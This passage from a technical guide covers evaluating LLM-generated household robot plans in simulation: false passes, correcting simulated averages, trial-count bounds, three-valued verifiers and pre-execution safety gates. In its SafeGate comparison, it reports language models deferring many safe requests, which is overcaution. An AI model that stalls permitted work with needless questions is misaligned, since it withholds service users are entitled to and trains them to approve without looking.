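| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

SIMPLER's averages cover only three of the four changes, because it has no test with unfamiliar objects. The averages also hide large differences. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed. VLA-Arena and REALM each still identified the best real policy under three of the four changes, so a simulator with weak correlations may be good enough for a developer who only needs to find the best policy.

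The real rankings are also uncertain. Each policy had five real runs per task under each change, or 45 over the nine tasks. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so two similar policies could easily swap ranks by chance.

The team also measured which changes hurt performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did, followed by moved objects. REALM reproduced that order, but VLA-Arena reversed it, so someone using VLA-Arena to decide where to add safeguards would have started with moved objects instead of unfamiliar ones.

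Training the policies briefly on data from REALM brought its rankings closer to the real ones, raising $\rho$ from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated policies responded less realistically to the changes, probably because they had overfitted to the simulator. The team picked the best amount by comparing the results from each with real results, so part of the improvement may be luck.

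One experiment in REALM replaced a banana with five other objects, including a carrot and a cucumber. The policies' success rates changed, but their ranking did not. That is reassuring for choosing a policy, but a plan check has to decide whether a particular robot can safely pick up a particular cucumber, and for that the success rate matters more than the ranking.

### A perfect correlation with false passes

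Suppose three planners each write 100 plans, of which 90, 80 and 70 are harmless in reality, and the simulator also passes 90, 80 and 70. The correlation between the real and simulated totals is 1, and the average error is zero. The first planner's ten rejected plans may be the ten harmful ones, in which case the check is perfect. But the ten harmful plans may all be among the 90 that passed, in which case 11% of the passes are false and every rejection is a false alarm. The correlation is the same in both cases because it compares only totals.

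The correlation of 0.989 that *RoboWorld* (2026) reports between a learned video simulator and real trials of eight policies has the same limitation.

A simulator can also rank policies correctly even when its success rates are far off. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) rebuilt three real workspaces in simulation and compared two policies on three tasks in each. The simulated ranking matched the real one in eight of nine comparisons, although the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth, which involved moving a cup, the two policies' real success rates were 40% and 35%, while their simulated rates were 38% and 74%.

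The simulator attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so it misses failures caused by slipping. This may have little effect on a ranking of two policies if both grip equally well. But checking a plan in the same simulator would be a poor way to find out whether the robot will drop a knife.

The team also tested whether image quality could identify the reliable rankings, which would reduce the need for real trials. The best of five quality scores was right in 32 of 45 cases, compared with 35 for assuming that every ranking was reliable.

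Success rates don't measure harm unless the test for success includes it. Wan and colleagues note that the benchmarks that score safety separately all show that policies that complete more tasks are not safer. A simulator that predicts task success perfectly may therefore be little help in identifying dangerous plans.

### An invented test of 200 plans

Suppose an operator runs 200 plans both in simulation and on the real robot, with someone standing by to stop the robot. The sample includes plans that the check rejected, so that the operator can count false alarms.

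| | Harmful in reality | Harmless in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Fails in simulation | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The simulator's verdict matches reality for 158 plans, or 79%. That figure is of little use to an operator because it treats 36 needless refusals and six passes of harmful plans as equal errors. The risk of acting on a pass is the share of passed plans that prove harmful, $6/150 = 4\%$. The same six plans are 30% of the 20 harmful ones, which is the miss rate. Either figure might be called a "false-positive rate", so a report that uses the term should state the denominator.

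In their survey, Li and colleagues recommend measuring the share of accepted runs that actually fail. This requires a random sample of accepted runs and an independent check of each outcome. They find that few studies report this share.

The 4% is still misleading, because the harms are not spread evenly. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals.

| Plans that passed | Number | Harmful | Share | Plausible range |
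|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cutting or heating | 15 | 5 | 33% | 12–62% |
| Without | 135 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.02–4% |
| All | 150 | 6 | 4% | 1.5–8.5% |

When a plan involves cutting or heating, which the simulator represents badly, one pass in three is false. The pooled rate is much lower because only a tenth of the passing plans involve either process. In a household where half of them did, the pooled rate would be about 17%, with the same simulator and robot.

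The rate for cutting and heating plans is far above the 1% limit that applies if harm is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. The rate for the other plans appears to be below the limit, but the data are also compatible with a rate of 4%, so 135 trials are too few to tell.

The operator should choose the categories before looking at the results, preferably from the hazard inventory, because anyone who searches through enough categories afterwards will find one that looks dangerous by chance. Extra trials are also worthwhile for the category with few plans and many harms. When calculating the overall rate, the operator must then weight each category by how often it occurs in normal use.

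### SureSim: correct the simulated average

Real trials are slow and simulated ones are cheap. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present SureSim, a method that uses a few paired trials to correct the average of many simulated ones. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

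The first term is the average score over $N$ simulated runs. The second is the average difference between the real score $y_i$ and the simulated score $f_i$ over $n$ paired trials.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 74% of the time in reality. The corrected estimate of its real success rate is $0.90 + (0.74 - 0.88) = 0.76$. This is slightly higher than the 74% from the real trials alone because the paired tasks were a little harder than average, at least in simulation.

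The correction removes the simulator's average bias, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the simulator predicts individual results fairly well. The uncertainty depends mainly on how much $y - f$ varies:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y-f) = \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f$$

Here $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across paired trials. The result is smaller than $\sigma_y^2$, the variance of the real scores alone, only if $\rho > \sigma_f / (2\sigma_y)$. If the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

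In the example, the best case is that every real success was also a simulated success. The estimate is then accurate to within about 7 percentage points, compared with 9 for the real trials alone. If the paired results were unrelated, the margin would be about 11 points, and the 2,000 simulated runs would have made the estimate worse. (These margins are approximations. SureSim calculates its intervals with a method that remains valid for small samples.)

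Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a real robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. The robot had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for partial success. The researchers built a 3D model of each object from a single picture and took over 2,000 other simulated objects from an existing library. To make each pair of real and simulated trials more informative, they used the same random seed for both and averaged the simulated score over 20 starting positions close to the real one.

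| Policy | Correlation across paired trials | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows use the same policy and simulator. One starting position was harder than the rest in simulation and in reality, and leaving it out removed almost all the correlation. A simulator may therefore distinguish easy tasks from hard ones and still be useless for tasks of similar difficulty.

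Adding simulated runs eventually stops narrowing the interval if the number of paired trials stays fixed. With 60 paired trials for the first policy, 700 additional simulated objects narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.160. For the general policy, the interval stopped narrowing within 5,000 simulated runs because the correction still relied on 60 pairs.

### Pair the tasks that matter

SureSim assumes that the paired trials and the additional simulated ones are random samples from the same distribution as the tasks of interest. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this in their experiments, because nobody has a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models. They removed library objects, such as plates, that had no real counterpart in category or shape.

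An operator who pairs only kitchen tasks that are easy to reset, such as moving cups and boxes, breaks the assumption. The resulting correction reflects the simulator's error on those tasks, so applying it to plans for frying chicken gives a precise number with no basis. The operator can estimate a separate correction for cutting and heating, but only from real trials that include them.

A repair loop also changes the distribution of plans, so the paired trials should use a random sample of the plans that come out of the loop. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a simulated robot that sometimes left an object hovering over a tray. As its controller improved, the share of all runs in which the judge accepted a hover fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. But the share of hovers that the judge accepted rose from 31% to half, because a larger share of them were in a position where it couldn't recognise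 the mistake. A miss rate measured before the improvement would have been too low for the improved controller.

Even a correct SureSim estimate is an average over many tasks, so an estimate of 76% doesn't identify which plans fall in the other 24%.

### What no harm in n trials proves

A serious harm may never occur during testing. Let $p$ be the chance that a passing plan does harm. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

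$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$.

| Trials without harm | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An operator needs about 300 real trials without harm to show that the risk is below 1 in 100. If one trial causes harm, the upper limit on the risk rises to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials, and the operator needs roughly 470 trials in total. In the invented test, even with a perfect record on the 15 cutting and heating plans, the risk could still have been as high as 18%.

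Simulated runs can't replace these real trials, because the trials measure how often the simulator is wrong. Automating them helps for some tasks. *AutoEval* ran about 850 real trials in 24 hours with three human interventions, enough to put an upper limit of about 0.35% on the rate of harm if none had caused harm and all had been independent. But its robot could reset the scene by itself, which isn't possible after cutting an onion.

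Even a large set of trials may include few that are independent. Slicing 300 onions from one bag with one knife tests that bag and that knife thoroughly, but might miss the harm that comes with a blunt blade or a large squash. Ten runs in each of 30 kitchens would be better evidence, although runs in the same kitchen would still resemble each other.

The observer also has to notice the harm. If a test detects only a fraction $d$ of real harms, the limit becomes $3/(nd)$. With a latent failure such as contaminated food, $d$ may be close to zero unless someone swabs the board or measures the meat's temperature. This makes 300 meals without a complaint much weaker evidence of safety than 300 meals that passed such a test.

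### When nobody can try the harm for real

When a robot's plan could cause harm, a real-world test can usually stop before the harm occurs and measure the condition that would cause it, or substitute a safer material. For example, an operator should check whether chicken is undercooked without serving it to anyone.

| Harm | Possible test | What may differ from the real thing |
|---|---|---|
| Illness from undercooked chicken | Cook real chicken, probe the thickest part and throw it away | The probe may miss the coldest spot |
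| Bacteria carried to the salad | Put fluorescent gel on the chicken and look for it under an ultraviolet lamp | Gel may spread more or less easily than bacteria |
| A scald from hot coffee | Use dyed cold water and a dummy | The dummy doesn't move out of the way, or into it |
| A cut hand | Use a blunt replica knife and a dummy hand with a force sensor | The replica may bend or slip differently |

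A substitute needs testing too. For the gel, someone could compare its spread with that of a harmless bacterium in a laboratory. The survey by Li and colleagues includes a cautionary example from robotic endoscopy, in which a robot guides a camera into the body. Replaying recorded data appeared to support one combination of controllers, but that combination completed none of 16 physical insertion attempts, all of which ended in an emergency stop.

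For very rare harms, the operator can test the stages separately. Suppose a scald requires the robot to drop a mug and the coffee then to reach someone. Showing directly that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a scald. If each stage has a chance below 1 in 100, the product is below 1 in 10,000, and about 370 clean trials of each stage are enough to show that with 95% confidence overall. (Each stage needs slightly more than 300 because both limits have to hold at once.)

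The second set of trials has to start from realistic drops. If the robot drops mugs mainly while handing them to people, dropping them at random places on the counter will make scalds look much rarer than they are. Calibrating a simulator's cutting force against a real knife is also a component test, and it likewise covers only the foods and movements that someone measured.

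## Decide what to do with a plan the simulator cannot settle

A plan check that can only answer "pass" or "fail" must give one of those answers even when it has no information about a hazard. It usually passes the plan, because it looks for violations and accepts the plan if it finds none. A third verdict, "not settled", separates these plans from the ones the check has grounds to accept, but it helps only if the operator then follows up on the unsettled plans.

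### An unlabelled bottle

Suppose someone asks a robot for a glass of water, and the only bottle on the counter is unlabeled and holds a clear liquid. The scene description lists the bottle but not its contents. A safety rule forbids serving bleach.

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the description is false. The description doesn't list bleach in the bottle, so there is none, and the plan passes. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is unknown, so the bottle may contain bleach and the plan is not settled.

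Let $K$ be the recorded facts and rules, let $H$ be the statement that the plan does harm, and let $K \vdash H$ mean that $H$ follows from $K$. The verdicts are then

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{fail} & \text{if } K \vdash H \\ \text{pass} & \text{if } K \vdash \neg H \\ \text{not settled} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A two-valued check that searches for violations passes every plan for which $H$ doesn't follow from $K$. It therefore passes both plans that can be shown to be harmless and plans about which nothing is known.

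The closed-world assumption can also cause false alarms, depending on how somebody words the rule.

| Rule | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the plan if the bottle contains bleach | Pass | Not settled |
| Accept the plan only if the liquid is drinkable | Fail | Not settled |

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* gives a similar example with a stove. PDDL, a common language for describing planning problems, makes the closed-world assumption. If a plan requires a working stove and nobody has recorded that the stove works, a PDDL-based check rejects the plan. An operator whose checker has only two verdicts should therefore word the important rules to require evidence of safety.

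A plan usually involves several hazards, each with its own verdict. The plan should fail if any verdict is "fail", and otherwise remain "not settled" if any verdict is "not settled". No simulator represents every conceivable hazard, so no plan could pass if this rule covered them all. A pass therefore has to refer to a written list of hazards, and a person has to take responsibility for what the list leaves out.

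### A verifier that can answer "unknown"

The verifier in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* uses the open-world assumption. It stores facts about the scene together with general rules, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from them. The verifier applies each skill to a copy of the scene, runs the reasoner and looks for anything that meets the definition of an unsafe state.

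In one example, the robot has to heat a pot in a microwave. The scene description doesn't list the pot's material, but the reasoner applies a general rule that pots are metal. When the plan turns the microwave on at step 7, the reasoner concludes that there is metal in a running microwave, and the plan fails.

If the verdict is "unknown", the system asks the user, adds the answer to its facts and checks again. After a fixed number of rounds without a safe plan, it rejects the task, so it never runs an unsettled plan by default.

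On the paper's 210 kitchen tasks, the full system produced no hazardous plans and reached the goal 77.3% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the planner alone. Much of the improvement came from the rules. When the planner received them as text, with no verifier, 0.9% of its plans were hazardous and it reached the goal in 70.5% of tasks.

The system also produced plans for 12.1% of the tasks it should have refused. The count of hazardous plans may still have been zero because the planner found harmless ways to meet those requests, or because the count missed the same hazards that the rules missed.

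To test the "unknown" verdict, the team altered the scene descriptions of three tasks. They recorded a plate as both plastic and metallic, marked the contents of a spray bottle as unknown, and deleted the knife from a tomato-slicing task. The system produced no hazardous plan in any trial.

In all three tasks, however, the verifier could detect the alteration from a contradiction, an explicit "unknown", or the absence of a tool that the plan needed. A bottle of bleach that the camera missed would leave no such evidence. The paper's detailed procedure returns "safe" whenever the reasoner finds no unsafe state, so the plan again passes by default. One of its sample rules catches objects of unknown material in a running microwave, but only if the description marks the material as unknown.

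The paper acknowledges part of this problem. Without a suitable rule, the system wouldn't flag putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe. The team's remedy is to write broad rules, such as one against microwaving any living thing. They also warn that the word "verifiable" may create "a false sense of absolute security", because the system can't protect against risks its rules don't capture. They want a person to stay involved.

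The hazard inventory already lists the variables that each safety rule depends on, so a small addition would let the checker test whether each of them has a value before applying the rule. If any is blank, the verdict is "not settled". This would catch the unlabelled bottle, but not a bottle missing from the scene. Missing objects are a concern because the paper's own camera-based system achieved an F1 score of only 76.3% at naming the objects in 30 simulated scenes.

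### A gate that can ask before the robot plans

The check can also come before there is a plan. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, which decides whether a request should reach the planner at all. A language model lists the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, along with any missing information. Fixed rules then determine the outcome, and the first that applies wins:

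1. Reject the request if it involves a severe hazard that no precaution can prevent, such as throwing a knife at somebody.
2. Ask the user if it's unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Stop if SafeGate's library has no precautions for a hazard, until somebody adds them.
4. Ask if critical information is missing, or if the model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists.
5. Otherwise authorise the request, with conditions that the plan must meet.

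Obi and colleagues tested the gate on about 230 requests that they had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The right response to an ambiguous request was to ask for more information. The comparison included two language models with the same three options, as well as SELP and RoboGuard, which check requests against written constraints and can only accept or reject them.

| System | Safe requests accepted | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe requests deferred | Ambiguous requests deferred |
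|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | not possible | not possible |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | not possible | not possible |

SafeGate rarely asked about safe requests, but it also failed to ask about most of the ambiguous ones. Obi and colleagues suggest that it could resolve some of these by reasoning, although they had labeled them as needing a question. GPT-4o asked about nearly all the ambiguous requests and almost half of the safe ones. Anyone who gets that many needless questions will probably start answering yes without looking. Gemini asked about safe requests more often than ambiguous ones, so the user could learn very little from being asked. Newer models may be better at judging when to ask.

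The team also ran 30 hazardous tasks in AI2-THOR, ten of which lacked information needed to judge them. One request was to bring "the bottle" to somebody, with no indication of what was in it. SELP and RoboGuard authorised all ten, while SafeGate authorised none of the 30. This clearly shows how a check that can only authorise or refuse handles missing information. It is weaker evidence for SafeGate, since a gate that refused everything would have scored just as well.

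SafeGate's rules are fixed, but a language model supplies the hazards and unknowns they use. If the model doesn't list the bottle's contents as unknown, the last rule authorises the request.

### Try the cheap remedies first

The cheapest way to settle a plan is often to ask somebody. Suppose again that a needless refusal costs 1 unit and harm costs 100. Let a question cost 0.1, and let $p$ be the chance that the plan is harmful. The expected costs are

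$$\text{go ahead: } 100p \qquad \text{refuse: } 1-p \qquad \text{ask: } 0.1$$

If the person always knows the answer, asking is the best choice for any $p$ between 0.1% and 90%. But if they call a harmful plan safe one time in ten, the expected loss from asking is $0.1 + 10p$, and asking is the best choice only up to about 8%. Above that, refusing is better.

The question should be something the person can answer by looking or remembering, such as "Has raw meat been on this board since you last washed it?" Asking "Is this plan safe?" leaves the whole check to someone who may not have read the plan. The system should store the answer with the time it was given, because the board may not stay clean.

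If the missing fact is visible, the robot can look again. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that asks a vision-language model a question, such as whether a cup is on a table, in five wordings. If the answers agree, the robot also asks whether the view is good enough to tell. If the answers disagree or the view is poor, it moves in a direction the model suggests and tries again.

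In 100 real trials of four household tasks, including cutting a lemon, the robot succeeded 88% of the time, versus 76% for a comparable system that couldn't choose new viewpoints. However, when the robot runs out of viewpoints, the procedure returns the majority answer, true or false. A plan check should return "not settled" instead. Agreement among the five answers is also fairly weak evidence, since the same model can misread the same picture five times.

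Another option is to change the plan to avoid the step the simulator can't represent. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, a planner that learned why a metal pot can't go in the microwave poured the soup into a glass bowl instead. This removed the risk of sparks but added a pouring step, and spilled liquid vanishes in AI2-THOR. A changed plan therefore needs checking against the whole hazard list again, including hazards the simulator doesn't represent.

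Frying an onion is a better example. Tipping slices into hot oil can make the oil spit, which AI2-THOR doesn't simulate. The robot can avoid that step by putting the oil and slices into a cold pan before turning on the burner, though the oil can still overheat later.

If changing the plan doesn't help, the operator can add a cautious rule, such as serving drinks only from bottles with a readable label. A plan that would have been "not settled" for lack of evidence is then marked "fail". A rule doesn't depend on anyone's memory, as a question does, so for the cutting board the rule to always wash it first is probably better than asking.

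### Check the effect after each action

A robot can also check whether each action had its intended effect before moving on. Oloo and colleagues tested this in OmniGibson on five household tasks, with grasping and cutting set to fail half the time. In half of those failures nothing changed, and in the other half the object or the knife fell nearby.

| When the robot checks | Average success, five tasks | Success at halving an egg |
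|---|---|---|
| Before and after each action | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| Only after | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| Only before | 41.5% | 55.0% |

Checking afterwards helped more than checking beforehand, largely because the most common failures in this test can't be seen until the action is over. The robot could also recover easily from most of these failures, for example by trying again if the egg was still whole.

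The scores measure finished tasks, not harm, so a dropped knife counts only as a setback. Each attempt at cutting had a 50% chance of success, a 25% chance of changing nothing and a 25% chance of dropping the knife. A robot that retries until it succeeds will drop the knife at least once in a third of its cuts ($0.25 / 0.75$), compared with a quarter for a robot that stops after one attempt. At these deliberately high failure rates, effect checks therefore lead to more cut eggs but also more dropped knives.

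*DualTHOR* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AI2-THOR with similar random failures. When the robot picks up a cup of coffee, it succeeds 80% of the time, spills the coffee 10% of the time and breaks the cup the other 10%. A planner can respond to a broken cup by finding another, and the simulator has an "Undo" function, but neither helps a person who has been scalded by the coffee.

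An effect check prevents harm only if the robot can detect the problem and respond before anyone gets hurt:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

| Action | What the check could find | Time left before harm | Is checking afterwards enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roasting chicken | The centre is at 60°C | Until somebody eats it | Yes, the chicken can go back in the oven |
| Slicing salad with a dirty knife | The contamination record has changed | Until somebody eats it | Yes, the robot can throw the salad away |
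| Leaving a burner on | The knob is still turned | Usually minutes | Yes, if the robot checks soon |
| Pouring water into hot oil | Burning oil is in the air | None | No |
| Handing somebody hot coffee | The mug is slipping | A fraction of a second | No |

Before the robot starts either of the last two actions, the operator needs a reason to expect no harm, or a change that would make any harm less severe, such as serving the coffee lukewarm in a cup with a lid.

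A supervised physical trial is the most expensive option for a plan that the other remedies leave unsettled. A person with a stop button can prevent slow harm but, like an effect check, would react too late to prevent a splash of oil. The trial therefore needs safer substitutes like those described for paired trials, such as cold water and a dummy. A single trial is good for finding gross faults, but one success rules out only a risk of harm above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence.

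### State what the simulation may decide

Engineers in other fields have had to define when a decision may rest on a simulation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It requires engineers to record a simulation's intended use, including the decisions its results will inform, and its assumptions, with the reasons for them and their consequences.

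The standard distinguishes the limits of a simulation, within which the program produces results, from its domain of validation, where somebody has compared those results with reality or another accepted reference and found that they agree well enough. If an operator set a simulator's heating rate by measuring real chicken legs, a whole turkey would be within the limits, because the simulator will return a temperature for it, but outside the domain of validation.

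When development ends, the team records the simulation's permissible uses, which depend on its intended use, assumptions, limits and validation. Anyone who later wants to use the simulation for a new purpose compares that purpose with the record. Validation for moving mugs doesn't cover frying, even if the simulator includes a frying pan.

NASA also separates two kinds of uncertainty. One is natural variation, such as differences between onions. The other is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how sharp a particular knife is. Measuring the knife reduces the second kind, but onions will still vary, so the plan has to work across that variation.

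The standard only recommends recording which aspects of a simulation nobody has validated. For a plan check, that list should be compulsory, because it shows the operator which parts of a pass are unsupported. The effort spent on the rest should depend on the consequences of a wrong decision and how heavily the decision relies on the simulation. A simulated check that is the only safeguard before a robot heats oil needs far more scrutiny than one for moving cushions. A companion handbook from NASA (2026) adds an appendix on use statements, as well as guidance on applying the standard to AI models that would be relevant to learned video simulators.

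Vehicle regulators have taken a similar approach. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems (EUR-Lex) specifies physical tests and has separate principles for assessing the credibility of virtual ones. For automated driving, UNECE's *ADS* (2024) contains draft provisions for assessing a manufacturer's virtual testing. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, describes simulation as one part of a safety assessment that also includes audits, track tests and tests in real conditions. A robot operator can likewise require some evidence from outside the simulator for every serious hazard.

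SafeGate draws on two international safety standards, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 12100 for machinery. Obi and colleagues adapted the hazard categories but say they didn't implement the standards in full, so passing a gate like this is not evidence that a robot complies with the standards.

### A record for "slice the onion and fry it"

This invented record applies these ideas to one plan. A "pass" in the hazard table may be based on the simulation, a precaution or both.

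| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the robot may carry out this plan once, in this kitchen, this evening |
| Plan | Wash the knife and board, clamp and slice the onion, put the knife away, put oil and slices in a cold pan, turn the burner to low, turn it off after eight minutes |
| Simulator | AI2-THOR, with the version and settings on file; a potato stands in for the onion, and a separate program tracks contamination |
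| Scene | Scanned at 17:40; valid until 18:10 or until somebody moves something |
| Validated range | Picking up, carrying and putting down rigid objects: 320 paired trials without harm, so the risk is below about 1% |
| Not validated | Slicing and frying |

| Hazard | Result in simulation | What the simulator doesn't represent | What the operator did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The burner stays on | The plan turns it off | Realistic cooking time | Fitted a timer that cuts the power after ten minutes | Pass |
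| The knife or board is dirty | None | Contamination | Added the washing step and confirmed it in the contamination record | Pass |
| A child reaches the knife or pan | None | Children | Asked the parent, who shut the kitchen gate; the robot stops if its camera detects anybody nearby | Pass while the gate is shut |
| The blade slips | The potato turns into slices | Force, friction and rolling | Clamped the onion, set a force limit and kept people out of reach | Pass |
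| Slices fall on the floor | The slices stay on the board | Slices rolling away during the cut | Added a camera check after slicing | Pass |
| Hot oil spits or catches fire | The pan becomes hot | Oil and its temperature | Changed the plan to start with a cold pan; has no oil thermometer and no real frying trials | Not settled |

The simulator could not settle this plan. The robot may wash and slice the food and fill the pan, but a person must turn on the burner and stay with it. Before the robot fries anything alone, the operator will fit a thermometer that cuts the power if the oil gets too hot, and run supervised trials with it.
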